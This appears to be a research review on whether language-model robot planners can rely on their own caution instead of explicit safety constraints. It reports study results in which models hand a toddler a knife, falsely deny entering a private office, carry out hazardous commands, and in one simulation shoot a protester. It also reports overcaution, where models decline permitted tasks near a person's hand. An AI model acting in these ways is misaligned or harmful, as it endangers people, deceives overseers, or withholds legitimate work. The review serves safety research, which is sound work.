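AlphaAdj and KNOWS read signals from inside a large model, but a separate program turns those signals into a constraint. That program would be unnecessary if the model acted carefully whenever it was likely to be wrong. Robots would then need fewer hand-written rules and would avoid many of the detours and refusals that constraints cause.

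This possibility depends on three claims: the model's internal state contains information about its likely errors, the model acts more cautiously when it is unsure, and that caution is reliable enough to replace a constraint. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next, because a network can contain accurate information about its likely errors that never affects its actions, and a robot can be cautious in most uncertain situations but not reliably enough to replace a constraint.

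### Confidence in a VLA's action tokens

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the probabilities inside a VLA predict if it will complete its task. Many VLAs write actions as tokens, often one for each dimension of the movement. The confidence score at step $t$ is the average probability of the chosen tokens:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)}.$$

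Here $D$ is the number of dimensions and $p_{t,k}^{(d)}$ is the probability that the model assigns to option $k$ in dimension $d$. The average can hide low confidence in one dimension. If the model assigns 0.95 to its choice in six of a movement's seven dimensions and 0.25 to its choice for the gripper, the score is still 0.85.

Zollo and Zemel treat the score as an estimate of the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. They mostly take it before the first movement, when a person could still step in. Their main measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ attempts into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

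$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If half the attempts have a confidence of 0.9 and succeed 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and succeed 60% of the time, the error is 0.10. They added the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, which also improves when successful attempts get higher confidence than failed ones.

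The experiments covered four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA), all fine-tuned for the simulated tasks. The raw confidence scores were miscalibrated, systematically too high for some dimensions of movement and too low for others. Whether a more successful model was also better calibrated seemed to depend on its architecture and training objective.

One remedy is to reword the instruction several times, for example "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and average the confidence over all versions, while the robot still acts on the original wording. This consistently lowered the calibration error across models and tasks. But every version uses the same camera image, so averaging can't correct a visual mistake they all share.

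The other remedy corrects each dimension separately:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma\Big(\alpha_d \max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)} + \beta_d\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The program fits $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ to past attempts with known outcomes. Gripper commands occur in nearly every demonstration, but wrist rotations are less common, so a single correction may not suit both.

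This work supports the claim that a VLA's internal state contains information about its errors, at least in simulation. The link is indirect, though, because a token's probability describes the next action, not the outcome. If two ways of grasping a mug would both work equally well, the model may give each 50%, and the score will be low.

A robot can also complete a task unsafely. If its task is to hand a knife to a toddler and it does so, a perfectly calibrated success score would be high. Neither remedy changes what the robot does.

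### A failure detector on hidden states

*SAFE* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, detects failures using the vectors from the VLA's final layer, just before the model converts them into an action. It therefore also works with VLAs that produce continuous motion instead of tokens. A small additional network learns to turn these vectors into a score for whether the attempt is failing. One version of this network scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other is an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next.

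Both versions have only one or two layers. The aim is to learn what failures have in common across tasks, and a larger network could instead memorise the training tasks. Performance on unseen tasks is more informative because a detector could score well on seen tasks just by learning that attempts to open a certain drawer usually fail. Gu's group chose how to combine the vectors based on performance on seen tasks, so the unseen tasks did not influence that choice.

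A successful detector shows that the network contains the information, but not that the VLA uses it. Failures may even be easiest to detect in a policy that doesn't use this information, because such a policy carries on until it fails. Internal signals may also predict task failures better than collisions. In *Successful but Unsafe*, signals from the outputs of navigation policies predicted collisions less well than depth geometry did.

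### Learned caution and the cost of fixed constraints

The best argument for leaving out an explicit constraint is that a robot can learn caution from data. People operating a robot slow down near fragile objects or look again when their view is poor. A policy that imitates them could pick up these habits without an engineer choosing how far the robot should stay from each class of object.

Such a policy could also do jobs that a fixed constraint rules out. RoboRisk, a benchmark in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), includes the instruction "Hand me the knife". A minimum distance between blades and hands would forbid every handover. In simulation, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra handed over knives and other sharp tools safely in 14 of 18 runs. It left three unfinished, and the reviewers judged one harmful. By contrast, the language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues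 reduced the robot's successes in moving a block by more than half.

This argument overlooks that the demonstrator and the robot are uncertain about different things. A person who can see the whole room will move quickly past an object that appears blurred in the robot's camera image, and the policy then learns to move quickly past blurred objects. Demonstrations also tend to contain few near-accidents. Training may still produce caution, but a test has to vary how much the robot can see to detect it.

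### Claude models in text and in a simulated robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text but did much worse with the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

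Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% does not estimate how often a household robot would bring a child a knife. But the result does show that a model can be much less safe in a robot than its text answers suggest.

The written version supplies the facts in words, so it tests judgement with little need for perception. Good results on it suggest that the weakness is in perception or in the step from perception to action. But the knife figure alone could combine several kinds of failure, since the model may not have recognised the toddler, or may have done so and still delivered the knife.

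These failures need different remedies. If the model had mistaken the toddler for an adult, a calibrated prediction set might have contained both labels, and a planner could have kept the knife away. If the model had recognised the toddler correctly, the set would have contained only the right label, and the planner would have needed a rule about knives and children.

Caution under uncertainty ought to help with perception errors. In any run where Haiku misread the scene, it either was not uncertain or was uncertain and made the delivery anyway. An external error signal could have helped in the second case, but there might have been no signal to use in the first.

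Fable's denials are failures of honesty. The runs in which it only suspected that it had entered the office bear directly on uncertainty, because it left its doubt out of its answer. In the runs in which it knew, its denials were false statements. The figure of 62 combines both kinds of run. Either way, a supervisor could not rely on the robot's own account. If the robot's position sensor works, a map with the office marked as forbidden would have kept it out, and a log of its positions would have shown where it had been.

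### Judgement that does not reach the action

Text and robot scenarios differ in many ways besides perception. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) kept the images the same. GPT-6 Astra controlled a small physical robot arm in three household tasks with obvious hazards, such as "put the knife in the toy basket". It never refused in 15 trials, attempted the harmful action in all of them and completed it in four. The control program prompted the model only for the next movement towards the goal. The model could stop only through an option meant for goals that the robot could not achieve, and it never cited the hazard.

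Grover then gave the model the same camera frames before the first movement and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. Its answers would have stopped all 15 harmful trials and none of the 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, the true rate of stopping harmful instructions could be as low as 82%. The result concerns refusal rather than uncertainty, since the hazards were common knowledge. But it shows that the model could make the right judgement and the control loop did not use it, a gap like the one between a failure detector and a policy.

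In a larger test, refusals depended heavily on the request. Robocurve, a company that builds robot benchmarks, ran 300 trials on real arms, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll and none of the 80 others, which included pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. GPT-6 Astra refused two of 100. The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test can't show which of the two led Fable to refuse.

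### Unexpected events in RoboRisk

RoboRisk's 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks test more than refusal. One category covers execution-time hazards, in which something changes after the robot has started. For example, a hand reaches into the basket where the robot is about to put a knife, a cat jumps into the box, or a person reaches towards a cup while the robot pours hot water. Stopping safely counts as a success. Human reviewers judged every run and counted likely harm as well as actual harm, for example when the robot carried a knife over a hand without touching it.

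Zhu and colleagues tested six general-purpose models as planners, with and without their external safety layer, LEASH. They ran four of the models in simulation and five on a real arm. The table gives the number of harmful runs with execution-time hazards, and a dash means they did not run the test.

| Planner | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with LEASH |
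|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 of 45 | 8 of 45 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Astra caused harm in only one of 45 runs, the best evidence here that a strong model can react safely without an external check. The real-arm results are too few to support any comparison. Some of the harm also had little to do with judgement, since Luna and Grok often moved the arm erratically and both struck the table on the real robot.

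The tasks measure whether a planner notices a visible event and responds in time, but not how it handles uncertainty, because nobody varied how clearly the camera showed the hand or the cat. They also can't detect excessive caution. No task in this category has a harmless interruption, such as a towel falling into the basket, so a planner that always stopped after lifting the object would get a nearly perfect score.

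### LEASH: a second model that approves each action

LEASH puts a written safety policy of 13 rules in the planner's prompt and uses three gates to review the task, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pour. At each gate, a fast decision model called Jev scores safety from 0 to 1 based on the current images. The gate approves the proposal if the score exceeds 0.5, or 0.3 for gripper openings and pours. A rejection at the task gate ends the task. After a rejection at either of the other gates, the planner has to propose something else or stop.

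LEASH applies an external check, but not a constraint derived from measured uncertainty. The score is a judgement of danger, and the thresholds are fixed numbers with no calibrated error rate, so LEASH provides no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

Its effect on execution-time hazards was large only for Luna, the planner with the most harmful runs. Sol's drop from four harmful runs to none and Astra's from one to none could both be due to chance. Gemini 4 Argon did not improve. Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini sometimes ignored the written policy and that 13 of its unsafe actions across the whole simulated benchmark passed the action gate. Another likely reason is that no gate monitors a movement already under way. If a hand enters the basket while the arm is carrying a knife towards it, the system does not check again until the planner proposes another action or the gripper is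 about to open.

Across all categories, LEASH reduced Astra's harm rate in simulation from 11.2% to zero and Sol's from 18.5% to 1.4%, while the rate of safe successes rose slightly. However, the planners without LEASH did not receive the policy, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the gates separately. Several of the 13 rules closely match groups of tasks in the benchmark. One prohibits carrying open liquids over objects that must stay dry, and others cover hot tools, medication limits and food allergies. The gains may be smaller for hazards that no rule mentions.

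The policy probably contributed much of the benefit with the stronger planners. Jev's task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals in simulation, and Astra and Sol refused the harmful instructions it let through. The action and release gates were over 98% accurate, but Zhu and colleagues could measure this only for approved actions, because rejected ones never ran. With a planner that rarely proposes anything unsafe, a gate that approved everything would have scored about as well.

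The gates are also slow for a moving hazard. Each call takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, so when the gripper opens, the approval is based on an image that old. Someone could reach into the basket in that time. The calls add little to a four-minute task, and LEASH lengthened the average run by less than 2%.

### More caution near a person

One observation from the real arm comes closer to testing uncertainty. In two tasks, the robot had to move a cleaver around a person's hand or place a knife close to it, with a mannequin standing in for the person. Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all declined without moving the arm, although Astra and Sol had rarely declined similar tasks in simulation. When Zhu and colleagues asked why, the models cited the cameras' accuracy and errors in calibrating them.

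When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once, with the same cameras and calibration. This suggests that doubt about the sensors did not cause the models' caution around the arm. The group suspects that built-in safety rules make the models too cautious around people.

The swap doesn't settle the question, because an error of 2 centimetres matters more when a cleaver is next to a hand than when it is next to a phone. A planner that weighed its uncertainty correctly would therefore also be more careful near the hand. Telling the two explanations apart would have required keeping the hand in place and changing the image quality. If the models declined equally often with sharp and blurred images, their caution would depend on the presence of a person rather than on uncertainty.

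LEASH did not help with this problem. A few runs with it lifted the arm, but none completed either task.

### Safety requirements stated or left out

The written policy in LEASH raises the question of how much a planner depends on someone telling it the rules. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated home. The benchmark has 25 household tasks, each with a safety requirement, such as turning off a tap within a few steps, closing the refrigerator after putting food in, or washing a bowl before using it. The robot has one arm and must find objects before it can go to them. A run succeeds only if the robot finishes every part of the task without breaking a requirement.

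All the models are from 2024 and 2025, so they are much older than the planners in RoboRisk. The first two result columns show successful runs, and the last two show the share of sub-goals completed regardless of safety.

| Model | Success, rules stated | Success, rules unstated | Sub-goals, rules stated | Sub-goals, rules unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 28.0% | 1.3% | 43.7% | 27.9% |
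| GPT-5 mini | 24.0% | 0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 20.0% | 0% | 30.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14.7% | 0% | 21.3% | 11.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.3% | 0% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that these models rarely include safety in their reasoning unless someone mentions it. The near-zero rates exaggerate this somewhat, because a model can guess that a tap should not run for long but not that the limit is three steps. The models also completed fewer sub-goals when the rules were not stated, so part of the drop is unrelated to safety.

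*SPOC* tests whether models can infer and follow rules. Its closest test of uncertainty gives the robot an action that leads straight to any object. With this action available and the rules stated, GPT-5 mini's success rose from 24% to 36%. Missing information therefore made the task harder, but the benchmark did not record whether it also made the robot more careful.

Even the best of these models failed in 72% of runs with the requirements written in the prompt. A language model can ignore a rule in its prompt, whereas an MPC planner or a CBF filter rejects every motion that breaks its constraint, as long as a permitted alternative exists. Newer models follow written rules much better, as Astra's results with LEASH show, but Gemini 4 Argon still sometimes ignored the policy.

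### How reliable caution would have to be

A low failure rate can still be too high for a robot that acts all day. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and behaves as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one movement in 10,000 goes wrong, an engineer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Astra's 45 runs with LEASH caused no harm, but at the same confidence level the true rate of harm could be as high as 6.4%.

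The systems with explicit constraints have not reached that level either. CoSMO's robot came too close to a hazard in about one episode in ten, and CORE's simulated robot mishandled two of 30 unsafe runs. Measured failure rates alone therefore don't justify using explicit constraints.

The advantage of explicit constraints is that an engineer can state the conditions under which they should hold. For example, AlphaAdj's filter depends on correct obstacle positions, and a conformal threshold depends on new scenes resembling the calibration scenes. If one of these conditions fails, the engineer knows what to check.

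A model's own caution comes with no such conditions, and it can change from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart, and on the same execution-time hazards Luna had 35 harmful runs and Sol had four. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated armed delivery robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. An operator who relies on the model's restraint has to test it again after every update, whereas a constraint that blocks the trigger would work with any of these models.

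### The missing experiment

None of these tests compares the same model on the same tasks with and without a constraint derived from its uncertainty. LEASH comes closest, but it also adds written rules and a second model's assessment. Seo and colleagues isolated the effect of an uncertainty term in UNISafe, but their world model was trained for a single task. It is not yet known whether such a constraint helps a general-purpose planner that may already be cautious.

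An experiment could have the robot carry a cup of water past an object that is sometimes a laptop and sometimes a tray, with images that range from sharp to badly blurred. It would need four conditions:

1. The model plans alone.
2. The model has the safety rules in its prompt.
3. The model has the rules, and a planner enforces the largest distance in a calibrated set of labels.
4. The setup is the same, but the label sets come from other, randomly chosen scenes.

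Comparing the second condition with the third would show what the constraint adds beyond the rules. The fourth condition controls for general caution, as the replayed scores do in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*. If the fourth condition prevented as much harm as the third, the uncertainty estimate would be adding nothing.

The first condition would test whether the model becomes more cautious on its own as the images get worse. A cautious model should slow down, look again, ask for help or take a wider route. If its behaviour stayed the same while harm increased, it would not be acting on its uncertainty, even if a detector like the one in *SAFE* could find an error signal in its activations.

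The comparison also has to hold task success equal, because a robot that rarely finishes anything causes little harm. In RoboRisk's test, the Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 runs but succeeded safely in only 28% of them. Suppose the model alone completes 80% of the tasks with 10% harm, and the constraint lowers these figures to 60% and 5%. The engineer should then relax the constraint until the robot completes 80% again. The constraint is worth having if harm stays near 5%, but if harm returns to 10%, the constraint has only made the robot do less.

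An 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm in 10% of runs and harm in 5% would require about 430 runs in each condition. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a simulated run with LEASH costs about $0.79, so the runs would cost roughly $340 per condition for each level of blur. They already made 276 simulated runs for each planner and method.
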